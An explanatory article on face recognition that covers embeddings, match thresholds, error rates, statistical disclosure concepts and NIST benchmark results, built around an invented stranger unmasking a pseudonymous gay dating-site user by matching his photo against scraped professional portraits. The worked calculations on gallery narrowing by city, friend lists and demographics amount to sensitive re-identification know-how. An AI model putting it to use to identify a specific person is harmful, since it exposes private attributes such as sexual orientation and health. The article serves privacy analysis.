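# Face matching of profile photos to public images: accuracy, disclosure of private attributes, and photo de-identification

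## How a photograph of a face can connect two sets of records

Face matching software compares photographs of faces to estimate whether they show the same person. Phones use it to unlock, border agencies use it to check passports, and police forces use it to search collections of mugshots. It also works on photos that people post of themselves. If someone's profile shows their face but not their name, software can compare the photo with named photos elsewhere. A match links the profile to the name and to any records under that name.

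In an invented example, Daniel Marsh, a 41-year-old accountant, has a profile on a dating site for gay men under the pseudonym "harborfox". It gives his age, his city and a photo a friend took on a beach last summer. He also has a profile on a professional networking site under his real name, with his employer and an office portrait from four years ago. The two profiles share no wording. A stranger who has seen the dating profile wants to identify harborfox and has collected 100,000 named portraits from the networking site.

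The beach photo is the probe, the photo of an unidentified person that someone submits for matching. The 100,000 named portraits are the gallery. Acquisti, Gross and Stutzman (2014), in *Face Recognition and Privacy in the Age of Augmented Reality*, carried out a real search of this kind between a dating site and Facebook. They define a match as a link between an identified face on one service and the unidentified face of the same person on the other. Software produces only a number, which a rule or a person uses to decide whether two faces match, and that decision may be wrong.

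### From a photo to a score

The software first runs a detector, which draws a separate box around each face in the beach photo and discards the rest of the image. If the detector finds no face, for example because Daniel has his back to the camera or has posted a picture of his dog, the process stops.

Next, the software aligns the face. It locates landmarks such as the eyes, nose, mouth and jaw, then rotates and scales the picture until they sit in standard positions. Daniel tilts his head in the beach photo and looks straight ahead in the office one, but after alignment his eyes are in about the same place in both. *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems* (Kilany and Mahfouz, 2026) describes flat rotation and resizing as the simplest method. Methods that need more computation build a three-dimensional model and turn the face to the front. Kilany and Mahfouz cite a result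 in which alignment raised the accuracy of FaceNet, a 2015 Google model, from 98.87% to 99.63%, removing about two thirds of its errors.

A neural network then converts the aligned face into an embedding, a list of numbers of fixed length. In a contemporary system described in *Frankenstein in the Pipeline* (da Hora, 2026), a scene of about 2 million pixel values yields five landmarks, then an aligned face of 12,544 pixels, then an embedding of 512 numbers. No single number represents the width of the nose or the color of the eyes. The network learns to compute these numbers by training on many photos of people whose identities the developers know. FaceNet was trained on sets of three photos, two of one person and one of somebody else. The training procedure penalized the network unless the first photo's embedding was closer to that of the second photo of the same person than to that of the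 other person's photo, by at least a set margin. ArcFace, a later method, imposes a margin on the angles between embeddings. The network can compute an embedding for any face, so Daniel need not have been among the people in the training photos.

Comparing two faces is now arithmetic. Most current models use cosine similarity, which for embeddings *a* and *b* is

*S*(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

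The top line multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the products. The bottom line divides by their lengths, so only their direction counts. Suppose embeddings had three numbers instead of 512. Daniel's beach photo gives (0.6, 0.8, 0), his office portrait gives (0.8, 0.6, 0), and a colleague's portrait gives (0, 0.6, 0.8). Each has length 1. The beach photo scores 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96 against Daniel's office portrait and 0.48 against the colleague's portrait.

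The last step is to apply a threshold. With the threshold at 0.7, the system declares the office portrait a match and rejects the colleague. In *AuraMask* (2026), a paper on photo filters that disrupt face matching, two embeddings count as one person if they are within a tuned distance of each other. The system's owner chooses the threshold. Grother (2026), in *Face Recognition*, a talk from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), treats that choice as a matter of policy.

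Scores from different products have no common scale, so a score means little without knowing how often comparisons between different people reach it. Grother's talk includes two photos of John Lennon, taken about five years apart, that four algorithms compared. One algorithm from 2025 gave 0.4118, a score reached by fewer than one in 2 million comparisons between different people. One from 2014 gave 0.562, which about one in 500 such comparisons reach, so the lower score was the stronger match. Another product from 2014 gave 2521, which almost half of all comparisons between different people reach.

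da Hora has a deeper objection, that closeness between two lists of numbers is not identity at all, and that institutions give the number more authority than the people who know the face. One need not accept the whole argument, which ends in a call for abolition, to take the narrower point. The 0.96 describes two photographs, and the claim that both show Daniel Marsh is an inference from it.

### One comparison or a search

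If the stranger already suspected Daniel, they would only need to compare the beach photo with his office portrait. This is verification, or 1:1 matching, which a phone does when it unlocks by face. Without a suspect, the stranger has to compare the beach photo with all 100,000 portraits and sort them by score. This is identification, or 1:N matching, where N is the number of people in the gallery. The portrait with the highest score is the rank-1 match.

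The information a search returns depends on what the gallery's owner stored with each photo. In Grother's illustration, one gallery photo is labeled "Bob on LinkedIn", and another shows an unknown person seen in London on a certain date. A match to the second would link two sightings of the same person without naming them. Every photo in the stranger's gallery is labeled with a name, so a match there identifies harborfox.

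Some systems act on the result with no human involved, which Grother calls "lights out" operation. The system returns only candidates above the threshold and treats the result as correct. In an investigation, the threshold is zero and the system returns a ranked list for a person to review. His example has eight candidates, with scores from 3.142 down to 0.016. A threshold of 3.0 would leave only the top candidate and drop the second, which scored 2.998, while a reviewer with the full list would see both.

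Human review can help when the match score is inconclusive. In a 2019 report on 1:N search, NIST found that for at least 5% of images, the right person often came first but with a score too weak to tell true matches from false ones. A reviewer can also use details the software ignores. Harborfox's profile lists his age as 41 and gives his city, so the stranger can rule out a candidate who graduated last year or one who works on another continent. With a few such details, an amateur may have a better chance of identifying someone than a mediocre score alone suggests.

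Ordinary reverse image search would not have found Daniel. It looks for copies of a picture, including resized or cropped ones, and the beach photo appears only on the dating site. If he had used the same photo on both sites, a copy search would have been enough. Face matching also handles that case, which is its easiest. The program that Acquisti and colleagues used gave scores from -1.5 to 20, and a score of 20 usually meant that the same photo was in both collections. But face matching can also link photos taken on different days with different cameras, as it did with Lennon's. Someone who chooses a new photo for a pseudonymous profile may therefore still be found by face matching, though not by a search for copies.

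### How the errors are counted

Testers use four rates, two for single comparisons and two for searches. The international standard *Information technology — Biometric performance testing and reporting* covers all four. The counts below are invented, and the best current systems do far better on good portraits.

| Rate | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| False match rate (FMR) | Share of comparisons between different people that the system wrongly declares matches | 2 of 10,000 comparisons: 0.02% |
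| False non-match rate (FNMR) | Share of comparisons between photos of one person that the system wrongly rejects | 6 of 200 comparisons: 3% |
| False negative identification rate (FNIR) | Share of searches that miss a person who is in the gallery | 4 of 100 searches: 4% |
| False positive identification rate (FPIR) | Share of searches for a person absent from the gallery that still return someone | 7 of 100 searches: 7% |

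Raising the threshold lowers FMR and FPIR because fewer comparisons between different people reach it, but it raises FNMR and FNIR because more comparisons of the same person fall below it.

The search rates also depend on how the search is set up. NIST (2021) writes them as FNIR(*N*, *R*, *T*) and FPIR(*N*, *T*), where *N* is the number of people in the gallery, *R* the number of candidates that someone examines and *T* the threshold. A bigger gallery holds more men who look like Daniel, and they may push him down the list. Examining more candidates makes it more likely that he is among them. With *T* at zero the system always returns somebody, so a search for someone who isn't in the gallery lists only the wrong people, and the reviewer has to reject them all.

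The errors also affect different people. If the search misses Daniel, the stranger still knows him only as harborfox, and Daniel never learns of the search. If Daniel had no networking profile and the search returned a man called Peter Hale, the stranger would get the wrong name, and Hale would be linked to a dating profile he never made.

### Identity disclosure and attribute disclosure

The terms for what the stranger learns come from official statistics. Census bureaus and tax agencies release microdata, files with one record per person and the names removed, and they worry about an "intruder" who works out whose record is whose. *The Risk of Disclosure for Microdata*, a paper by Duncan and Lambert from the late 1980s, uses "identity disclosure" to mean associating a person with a record, even if the intruder learns nothing else. Any sensitive information the intruder then obtains through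 that link is called "attribute disclosure".

Lambert returned to the subject in a 1993 article, and the definition now in common use is somewhat wider. *Measuring Risk*, a guide for statistical agencies that takes its definitions from that article, defines attribute disclosure as any case in which an intruder learns a new characteristic of a person from the released data. This can happen without identity disclosure. If a hospital publishes figures in which every female patient aged 56 to 60 has cancer, anyone who knows a 57-year-old woman who is a patient there can learn her diagnosis without finding her record. Both terms are still standard, and *Practical privacy metrics for synthetic data* (Raab, Nowok and Dibben, 2026) describes software that calculates a measure of each.

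Linking harborfox to Daniel Marsh is identity disclosure. It is also re-identification, which means attaching a name to a record that lacks one, although here Daniel left out the name himself and no agency removed it. When the stranger then reads who employs Daniel, that is attribute disclosure.

Duncan and Lambert also ask when an intruder should act on an uncertain link, and their answer carries over to faces with little change. Let *p* be the probability that the best candidate is the right one, and *q* the probability that the person is in the file at all. A wrong link costs the intruder *l*₁, and failing to link a person who is there costs *l*₂. An intruder who wants to keep the expected loss low makes the link when

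(1 − *p*) *l*₁ < *q* *l*₂

Suppose the stranger thinks there is a 60% chance that the top candidate, Daniel, is harborfox and a 70% chance that harborfox is somewhere in the gallery. Naming Daniel then has a 40% chance of being wrong, and naming no one has a 70% chance of missing harborfox. If both mistakes are equally bad, the stranger names Daniel, because 0.4 is less than 0.7. If a wrong accusation is three times as bad as a missed one, the stranger names no one, because 3 × 0.4 = 1.2, which exceeds 0.7. Duncan and Lambert add a malicious outsider, who only wants to embarrass the agency and announces a link however likely it is to be wrong. Similarly, a low probability of a correct match would not deter someone who wants to humiliate harborfox and does not much care whether the name is right.

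### Three routes to a private fact

The most familiar way to connect the records is through a name. The stranger matches the profile photo to a public photo labeled Daniel Marsh, then enters that name in an ordinary search engine and finds a fundraising page on which Marsh's sister asks for help paying for his kidney treatment. Face matching supplies only the name. The method works only if the gallery contains a named photo of him, the match is correct, a page states the fact, and the name is rare enough to identify one man. If the match is wrong, the stranger attributes somebody else's illness to harborfox.

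In other cases, simply having a profile on the site is sensitive. Acquisti and colleagues list sites where members commonly use pseudonyms, including dating sites, adult sites and a lending site where members report sensitive financial information. Daniel's colleagues already know his name, his employer and perhaps his kidney trouble, but they learn from a match that he has a profile on a dating site for gay men. The match adds information from the pseudonymous record to the named one, even if the profile is blank apart from the photo. A colleague could also start with the office portrait and search the dating site's photos for a match, because cosine similarity gives the same score in either order.

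In the remaining route, software can estimate something about the man from the beach photo alone, without a gallery or second photo to match it against. Grother distinguishes recognition, which identifies who is in an image, from analysis, which estimates other things, such as the person's age. Analysis is more contentious when it targets traits like sexual orientation or political leaning, which researchers have tried to predict from faces, with results that need to be assessed separately. Deleting the networking profile would protect Daniel from the stranger's search but would not prevent such an estimate. The estimate would be linked to harborfox, however, and to Daniel only if someone also learned his name.

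Statisticians call this inferential disclosure, meaning that the data let someone determine a characteristic more accurately than they otherwise could, though not with certainty. *De-Identifying Government Datasets* (Garfinkel, Near and colleagues, 2023) notes that identity and attribute disclosure, when carefully defined, are inferential disclosures made with high confidence. It also distinguishes a breach of confidentiality, in which a person's own data improve the inference about that person, from a general finding about a population that would hold without that person's data. A guess from a face does not fit neatly into either category. The software learned its rule from other people's photographs and did not need Daniel's for that, but it does need his picture to infer anything about him.

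## What calculation predicts about matches and false matches

Simple arithmetic gives a first estimate of how often a search like the stranger's would find the right man and how often it would return a wrong name. Most of the inputs below are invented.

### The chance of a correct link

To identify harborfox, the stranger needs Daniel to be in the gallery, a usable photo of his face to exist there, and the software to find it. The chance of a correct link is the product

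*P*(correct link) = *P*(in gallery) × *P*(usable photo, given in gallery) × *P*(found, given usable photo)

The chance of a correct link is the share of people the gallery covers multiplied by the hit rate, which is 1 − FNIR. Suppose 40% of the dating site's members also have a profile on the networking site, and 75% of those profiles show a usable face rather than a company logo, a dog or a face too small to match. The gallery then covers 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.3, or 30%, of the people the stranger might look for. With a hit rate of 0.95, the chance of a correct link is 0.3 × 0.95 = 0.285.

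If the database covers the right man with probability 0.3, a perfect recognizer would raise the chance of finding him only to 0.3. A stranger who always accepts the top candidate would still get a wrong name in the 70% of searches where the right man is missing, even with perfect software. Doubling the coverage to 0.6 would raise the chance of finding him to 0.57 with the imperfect software. Grother similarly writes that a search with a recent leading algorithm succeeds every time if the person is in the database, the stored photo is not too old, and the image is unmanipulated and of reasonable quality. He lists exceptions, including twins.

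The coverage figure has to fit the people in question. Men who hide their names on a dating site may also keep their faces off named profiles, which would make a figure for the general population too high. That figure could be too low if the site's members are mostly young professionals.

### How many false matches to expect

Now suppose the stranger's gallery has grown to 1,000,000 people, with coverage still at 0.3, and the threshold gives an FMR of one in a million. The software compares the beach photo with every portrait, so the expected number of false matches is

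*N* × FMR = 1,000,000 × 0.000001 = 1

This is an average, and individual searches vary. NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates* gives the chance that a search for an absent person returns at least one false match as

FPIR = 1 − (1 − FMR)^*N*

When *N* × FMR is small, the probability that a search produces at least one false match is almost equal to *N* × FMR. Here the probability is 63%. About 37% of searches produce no false match, another 37% produce one, and the remaining 26% produce two or more.

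Over 1,000 searches for different people, the stranger would get about 285 correct matches and 1,000 false ones. Only 285 of the 1,285 returned matches, or 22%, would be correct. With *c* for coverage and *h* for the hit rate, the general formula is

share correct = *c* *h* / (*c* *h* + *N* × FMR)

The stranger can improve on 22% by searching fewer people or by demanding a closer match.

| Search | Gallery | FMR | Chance of a correct match | Expected false matches | Share of matches that are correct |
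|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole gallery | 1,000,000 | 1 in 1 million | 0.3 × 0.95 = 0.285 | 1 | 22% |
| Same city only, coverage unchanged | 100,000 | 1 in 1 million | 0.3 × 0.95 = 0.285 | 0.1 | 74% |
| Whole gallery, lower FMR | 1,000,000 | 1 in 100 million | 0.3 × 0.90 = 0.27 | 0.01 | 96% |

In the last row, the lower hit rate gives the stranger 15 fewer correct matches per 1,000 searches, but the lower FMR gives 990 fewer false ones. That is a much better result for someone who can't check each name.

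These shares pool the matches from many searches. If a stranger runs one search and gets exactly one match, that match is slightly more likely to be correct than the shares suggest, because it can be wrong only if the search missed Daniel. The chance that a lone match is correct is 28.5% in the first row, 80% in the second and 97% in the third. Under Duncan and Lambert's rule, if both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the stranger should name the lone match from the city but not the one from the whole gallery at the higher FMR.

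An FMR of one in 100 million is hard to verify. In *Contamination at the Operating Point*, Dai, Taha and colleagues (2026) calculate how many comparisons a test would need. By a common rule of thumb, a test should be large enough to expect at least ten false matches, so verifying a rate of one in 100 million takes a billion independent comparisons. They estimate that IJB-C, a widely used benchmark, provides about 2.7 million at an FMR of one in a million. They also found that thresholds set using people in a model's training data were too lenient for other people. If the true FMR in the last row were one in 10 million, the share of matches that are correct would fall from 96% to 73%.

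Gallery size affects accuracy even when the searcher ignores thresholds and takes the top candidate. Suppose Daniel's two photos are rather different, and one in every 500,000 other people would score higher against the beach photo than he does. He would come first 82% of the time in a gallery of 100,000, but only 14% in a gallery of 1,000,000. *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (2026) reviews studies that found this pattern in practice. As the gallery grows, the best wrong candidates score higher, while the right person's scores stay about the same.

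### Narrowing the gallery

Harborfox's profile gives his city, so the stranger can discard everyone listed as living elsewhere. This helps as long as it removes a larger share of the false matches than of the correct ones. If Daniel's networking profile still lists the town he left two years ago, the filter removes him too. If this happens to a third of the people the stranger looks for, coverage falls from 0.3 to 0.2 and the chance of a correct link falls from 28.5% to 19%. However, 66% of the returned matches are correct, which is still three times the share when the stranger searches the whole gallery.

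A friend list can narrow the search much further. If harborfox mentions in a chat that he knows a certain bar owner, the stranger can search the owner's 400 friends on a social network. At an FMR of one in a million, the expected number of false matches is 0.0004. The stranger could lower the threshold until the FMR was one in 10,000 and still expect only 0.04 false matches. The lower threshold could match Daniel in a photo too poor to match in the big gallery.

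Filtering by age or sex helps less than the formula suggests, because FMR rises when the remaining people look more alike. Howard, Sirotin and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying the Extent to Which Race and Gender Features Determine Identity*, ran five commercial face algorithms on photos of 333 volunteers. All five rated two different people as more similar when they shared a gender and race. An iris recognition algorithm showed no such effect. If software never confused men with women, removing every woman from the gallery when searching for a man would halve the gallery without removing any false matches.

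The effect can be large. In NIST's *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)* (2019), one algorithm's FMR was more than ten times higher between people of the same sex, age group and country of birth than between people paired at random, for each of 24 countries. Suppose the stranger keeps only men of Daniel's age and ethnic background, which leaves 20,000 of the 1,000,000. With an unchanged FMR, the expected number of false matches would be 0.02, and 93% of returned matches would be correct. If FMR among these men is 20 times higher, the expected number would be 0.4, and 42% of returned matches would be correct. That is still better than the 22% for the whole gallery, but most of the apparent gain is lost.

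A city filter is less affected by this, as long as the city's residents are about as varied as the rest of the gallery, but it tends to keep a person's relatives among the candidates.

### Where a single false match rate fails

The formula *N* × FMR treats everyone in the gallery as equally likely to be mistaken for Daniel. An identical twin is far more likely to be mistaken for him than anyone else, and software often cannot tell identical twins apart. For the bar owner's list of 400 friends, the formula predicts 0.0004 false matches, but if Daniel's twin is on the list and the software accepts him, there is one false match.

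For a large gallery, the calculation can include twins as a separate term. According to Grother, about 0.7% of people in the United States are identical twins. If 30% of them have their twin in the gallery, and the software always accepts the twin, this adds about 0.002 false matches to the average search. That hardly matters when unrelated people already cause one false match per search. At an FMR of one in a billion, though, unrelated people would cause only 0.001, fewer than twins. Improving the general FMR therefore has a limited effect unless the software also gets better at separating close relatives. For siblings who are not twins, the chance of a false match is between that for twins and that for unrelated people, and depends on how alike the siblings look.

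In 2019, NIST found that false positive rates often varied between demographic groups by factors of 10 to more than 100. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* explains that most false positives come from real similarity between faces and occur even in pristine images, so better photographs would not solve this. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) reports that some developers had addressed the differences, but that the error rates of leading algorithms still generally differed between groups.

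To allow for this, NIST replaces the single FMR with a table of rates, one for each pair of groups. For a person from group *i*, the approximate rate is

FPIR*ᵢ* ≈ Σ*ⱼ* FMR*ᵢⱼ* *nⱼ*

where *nⱼ* is the number of people from group *j* in the gallery and FMR*ᵢⱼ* is the rate at which the software confuses members of the two groups. In NIST's invented example, a gallery contains 20,000 women and 80,000 men. The FMR is one in 100,000 between women, one in 10 million between men and zero between a woman and a man. Out of 1,000 searches for women who are not in the gallery, about 200 return a false match. Out of 1,000 searches for absent men, about 8 do. Women make up only a fifth of the gallery, yet they get 25 times as many false matches. Anyone who looked only at the overall rate, about 10%, would be wrong about both groups.

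These formulas assume that the software scores each gallery photo separately. NIST warns that an important minority of search algorithms adjust their scores to keep FPIR constant as the gallery grows. With such a product, a search of 1,000,000 people may return no more false matches than a search of 100,000, and limiting the gallery to one city would not reduce false matches. The only way to know whether a product works this way is to test it with galleries of different sizes.

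### Learning a fact without finding the person

The stranger can learn something about harborfox without identifying him, which is attribute disclosure without identity disclosure. Suppose the search returns five candidates who look equally plausible, and all five mention on their profiles that they served in the army. The stranger cannot tell which of them is harborfox, but if harborfox is one of the five, he served in the army.

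The same problem arises with *k*-anonymity, a privacy standard for published tables that researchers have also applied to photos. A table is *k*-anonymous if each record is identical to at least *k* − 1 others on the details that someone could link to outside data, such as age and zip code. *ℓ-Diversity*, a paper by Machanavajjhala, Kifer and colleagues first presented in 2006, gives an example in which Alice looks for her neighbor Bob in a hospital's *k*-anonymous table. She knows his age and address, so she can narrow his record down to one of four. All four patients have cancer, so she learns his diagnosis.

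They call this a homogeneity attack and estimate how often it could succeed. If 60,000 records are split into groups of five, with three equally common diagnoses unrelated to age or address, the chance that all five people in a group share a diagnosis is 3 × (1/3)⁵, or 1 in 81. About 148 of the 12,000 groups would have only one diagnosis, which exposes 740 people. Their remedy, *ℓ*-diversity, requires each group to contain a good mix of sensitive values.

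Alice has an advantage over the stranger because she knows that Bob is in the table. The stranger only knows that harborfox may be in the gallery. If *r* is the chance that he is among the five candidates, and *q* is the share of other men who served in the army, the chance that harborfox served is

*r* + (1 − *r*) *q*

If *q* is 20%, the coverage and hit rate from the first search give an *r* of about 0.285, and the five matching profiles raise the stranger's estimate from 20% to 43%. If other evidence raises *r* to 0.9, the estimate is 92%. A trait shared by the profiles on a candidate list is therefore weak evidence unless there is good reason to think the right person is on the list.

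The five candidates also resemble one another, so they are more likely than a random sample to share traits that go with age, sex or ancestry. The stranger could have guessed many of these traits from the beach photo anyway. The choice of gallery can matter more. If the stranger searches only the staff portraits of one accounting firm, every candidate works there, so a convincing match to any of them reveals harborfox's employer.

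Outside knowledge can reduce a mixed list to candidates who share an attribute. Machanavajjhala and colleagues give the example of a patient whose record is one of four, two with heart disease and two with a viral infection. Someone who knows that heart disease is very rare among people of the patient's nationality concludes that the patient has the infection. On the stranger's list, perhaps four candidates served in the army and the fifth did not, but the fifth is plainly too tall to be the man on the beach, so all the remaining candidates are veterans.

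Twins can produce the same kind of disclosure. If the only two candidates are Daniel and his identical twin, the stranger may never work out which of them is harborfox, but already knows harborfox's surname and birthday and who his parents are.

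## Benchmark tests of face recognition accuracy

The 95% hit rate in the calculations above was invented. Benchmark tests measure real hit rates by running searches whose correct answers the testers already know. In NIST's large tests, the leading algorithms find well over 99% of people when the photos are good portraits. Results on other photos vary much more.

### How NIST tests a search

Developers send NIST their software, and NIST runs it on photos that the developers never see, so nobody can train a model on the test photos. Entry is free and open to developers from any country, but they must show high accuracy in NIST's 1:1 test before entering the 1:N test. *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2018) uses a main collection of 26.6 million fairly well controlled portraits of 12.3 million people, along with three smaller sets of less controlled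 photos. Galleries hold up to 12 million people.

NIST needs two batches of searches. It chooses the threshold from the first, in which nobody searched for is in the gallery, so every match is false. Biometric Update's *NEC facial recognition takes top score in half of latest NIST 1:N*, a trade news report from February 2024, gives the permitted FPIR as three in 1,000. In a batch of 100,000 searches, NIST would pick the score that only 300 reached. In the second batch, everyone is in the gallery, and the FNIR is the share of searches that fail to return the right person at or above that score. Without a fixed FPIR, a developer could get a low miss rate by accepting weak matches.

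This threshold is strict. If the software scores each gallery photo separately, an FPIR of 0.3% with a gallery of 1.6 million people corresponds to an FMR of about one in 530 million.

### Error rates by type of photo

In 1997, the best software wrongly rejected 54% of true matches when its threshold let through one false match in 1,000 comparisons. *Multiple-Biometric Evaluation (MBE) 2010* (Grother, Quinn and Phillips, 2011) reports that this rate was 0.3% in 2010.

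Searches of large galleries took longer to become that accurate. In *State of the Art in Biometrics*, a NIST presentation, Grother, Ngan and Watson report that the miss rate for algorithms from Rank One Computing, an American developer, fell from 31% in 2018 to under 0.3% in 2023, with 1.6 million people in the gallery and an FPIR of 1%.

Accuracy depends heavily on the type of photo. The figures below come from older editions of NIST's test, as reported by ID Tech Wire, a trade publication, and *FRVT 1:N Identification*, a page by Neurotechnology, a company that took part. Each figure is for a leading algorithm at an FPIR of 0.3%.

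| Photos compared | Gallery images | FNIR | Restated by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mugshot with mugshot | 1.6 million | 0.16% | ID Tech Wire |
| Border photo with visa photo | 1.6 million | 0.35% | ID Tech Wire |
| Side view with mugshot | 1.6 million | 5.89% | Neurotechnology |

Side views produced about 37 times as many misses as mugshots, and dropping the threshold would have helped little. According to Neurotechnology, the best algorithm still failed to rank the right person first in 5.17% of side-view searches.

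A larger gallery lowered accuracy much less. Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test* (February 2023) reports that 99.88% of searches in a gallery of 12 million mugshots were correct. ID Tech Wire's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (July 2024) gives miss rates between 0.11% and 0.15% for leading algorithms at a stricter FPIR of 0.1%. The current leaders are probably somewhat better. IDEMIA Public Security (August 2026), a vendor describing its own results, announced that it ranked first on mugshots, including the gallery of 12 million, and that its errors on visa and border photos had fallen by more than 40%.

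The leading algorithms are also not typical of the products on sale. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* (March 2026) reports that more than 350 algorithms have entered the 1:1 test. The algorithm ranked 112th on border photos had an FNMR of 1.08% at an FMR of one in a million. A stranger using free or outdated software may get much less accurate results than those in the table.

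NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2020) cautions that the low error rates were measured on mugshots, most of them excellent, taken of cooperative people with an attendant present. Daniel's office portrait may be nearly as good, but nobody checked his beach photo for shadows or blur before he posted it.

### One man's portrait among 12 million

Grother demonstrated good face recognition software on casual photos in June 2026. He placed a 2004 portrait of himself in a gallery with 12 million other people and searched for it with other photos of himself.

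Using 15 algorithms from about 2023, he found photos of himself for which his portrait was the top match, with a high score. His head was turned 50 degrees in a photo from 2007 and 60 degrees in one from 2014. He wore sunglasses in a 2008 photo, and a shadow fell on his face in one from 2009. Photos from 2002, 2018 and 2019 were also matched successfully.

He then ran 10 algorithms on a harder set of photos. They identified him in a full side view from 2014, in a 2007 photo with his head tilted up or down by 55 degrees, and in a 2021 photo taken 17 years after the portrait.

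Searches with three of the photos produced poor results. One returned the portrait in first place but with a weak score. In another, a single Chinese algorithm listed him, in 15th place. In the third, the portrait ranked outside the top 50. Grother and his colleagues reported the same three failures with the same photos in *State of the Art in Biometrics*, so the results do not depend on software released in 2026.

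These results cover only one man, who chose the photos himself, so they don't provide an error rate. But they show that a match is possible despite a new pose, sunglasses and more than a decade of ageing, even in a gallery 120 times the size of the stranger's first one. For the stranger to match Daniel's beach photo, it would only need to be about as clear as Grother's snapshots.

Grother qualifies his statement that a search succeeds every time under the conditions given earlier. He requires the stored photo to be no more than "X years old" but does not specify X. Besides twins, his exceptions include covered faces, deliberate attacks, demographic differences and the details of the application.

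### Pose, light, blur and resolution

Grother uses the term "capture envelope" for the range of photos on which software should work reliably. It includes limits on head angle, lighting, expression, resolution, blur, closed eyes, image compression and anything that covers the face. The head angle limits he gives are 5 degrees for turning left or right or tilting up or down, and 8 degrees for leaning toward a shoulder. Many holiday photos fall outside these limits, unlike passport photos.

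Face recognition software can still work far outside the 5-degree limit. It found Grother in a full side view, but NIST's larger test had a higher error rate for side views, so such a match is less certain than one between two portraits.

Poor photos can also create false matches. Grother shows that both FNMR and FMR rise at a given threshold as a head turns further from the camera. In his example of a very small image, a picture of only 32 by 24 pixels gets a high score against a photo of somebody else. NIST explains that most false positives come from real resemblance between people, but these come from the image itself. If the stranger cropped harborfox's face from the back row of a group photo, the software might return the wrong name with a high score.

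### Ageing

Long gaps between photos reduce accuracy most for people who were young in the earlier photo. Grother gives results for a February 2024 algorithm from Clearview AI, which sells face search to police forces. NIST ran 3.8 million searches against a gallery of 1.6 million photos of people arriving by air, with at least ten years between the two photos of each person. When the gallery photo showed a young teenager and the search photo was ten years newer, the algorithm missed 15.5% of females and 22.3% of males.

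Accuracy was highest for people who were 30 to 60 years old in their gallery photo. Except among teenagers, men were easier to recognize than women. Ageing affected some algorithms much less than Clearview AI's. For example, another developer's miss rates rose only slowly as the time between photos increased from 10 to 15 years.

Daniel is 41 and his office portrait is four years old, so ageing would give him very little protection from face matching. A photo from his school days would be a less reliable way to find him.

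### Twins and siblings

Ordinary siblings can cause false matches, just as identical twins can. NIST scientist Mei Ngan's team used a photo of her sister to search a gallery of 12 million mugshots that included Ngan. Grother and colleagues report that ten algorithms ranked Ngan first, all with weak scores. A system with a strict threshold would have returned nobody, but a stranger who accepted the top candidate regardless of score would have misidentified the sister as Ngan.

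Apple gives a false match rate of about one in a million for Face ID, the feature that unlocks its phones. In a passage that Grother quotes, the company says the rate is higher for twins, siblings who look alike, and children under 13, whose features may not have fully developed.

Relatives also complicate the measurement of errors. In NIST's gallery of 12 million mugshots, some comparisons between supposedly different people score as high as true matches. Grother attributes these scores to twins and siblings, and to police records that list one person under two identities, so that a correct match is counted as an error.

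### Differences by birthplace, age and sex

NIST's 2019 study of demographic differences covered nearly 200 algorithms and more than 18 million images of over 8 million people, according to NIST's *Face Technology Evaluations*. The June 2026 talk has more recent figures.

One chart in the talk gives the FMR for men aged 20 to 35, using one algorithm at a threshold meant to produce three false matches in 100,000 comparisons. The actual rate was about one in 24,000 when both men were born in Poland, about one in 1,600 when both were born in Vietnam, and about one in 1,550 when both were born in Ghana. When one man was born in Poland and the other in Ghana, it was one in a million or lower. The same gallery can therefore pose a higher risk of false matches for some people than for others, depending on how many people from their region are in it.

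Age and sex add to the difference. In all six countries of birth that Grother charted for a second algorithm, false matches were most common between two women over 65. Their rate ranged from about one in 5,000 to one in 150, at a threshold with the same nominal FMR of three in 100,000.

False match rates in searches also differ by demographic group. At a threshold meant to give a false positive identification rate (FPIR) of 0.2%, one algorithm returned a false match in about one in 16 searches for East Asian women and about one in 1,300 for Eastern European men. These results are consistent with the differences NIST reported in 2025.

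Missed matches vary much less. For a competitive American algorithm, Grother and colleagues give FNMRs between 0.16% and 0.54% depending on country of birth. They attribute some of the difference to photography, because dark skin reflects less light and a camera that underexposes it records less of the detail the software uses. In travel simulations from 2021, NIST found that the more accurate algorithms made so few errors that differences by sex and race were insignificant. That is reassuring for travelers who want to be recognized, but it has little bearing on the chance of a false match in a huge gallery.

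### Overlap between training and test photos

Many academic papers report accuracy on public photo collections, often pictures of celebrities from the web. Developers train their models on similar collections, so the same celebrities can appear in both the training and test photos. In November 2026, Dai and colleagues measured how much this overlap raises the reported accuracy.

The main model was trained on WebFace42M, which has 42 million photos of about 2 million people, and tested on photos from MS1MV3, which has 93,431 people. To find people who appear in both, a separate model trained on other data was used to search the training collection for each person in the test set.

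The best match among 2 million faces can score fairly high by chance, so the researchers first searched for 4,000 people from the training collection while hiding each person's own entry. They set their cutoff at a score that only 0.1% of those searches exceeded. Of the people in MS1MV3, 88.6% scored above this cutoff, which suggests they were in the training collection too.

The researchers then removed these people from the test, along with duplicate entries, and left the model unchanged. About 10,000 people remained.

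| FMR | FNMR, everyone | FNMR, overlap removed | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.46% | 1.65% | 3.6 times |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.71% | 4.49% | 6.3 times |
| 1 in 1 million | 1.38% | 19.14% | 13.9 times |

The smaller size of the test set does not explain the increase. When Dai and colleagues drew 20 random groups of that size from the full set, FNMR at one in a million stayed between 1.24% and 1.87%. The 19.14% estimate is less precise, with a 95% confidence interval from 15.8% to 23.8%.

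This happens because training pushes the embeddings of different people apart, even when they look very alike. If the test includes people from the training data, the software gives unusually low scores to comparisons between them. A strict threshold depends almost entirely on the few highest scores between different people, so the tester sets it too low. At an FMR of one in a million, the threshold was 0.34 for the full test set and 0.53 without the overlap. Many true matches score between those two values, and the higher threshold rejects them.

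Two photos of the same person also scored lower when the model had never trained on that person. At a false match rate of one in a million, the lower scores alone multiplied FNMR by about 3.4, and the higher threshold multiplied it by another 4.1. At one in 10,000, the threshold barely changed, so nearly all of the increase in FNMR came from the lower scores.

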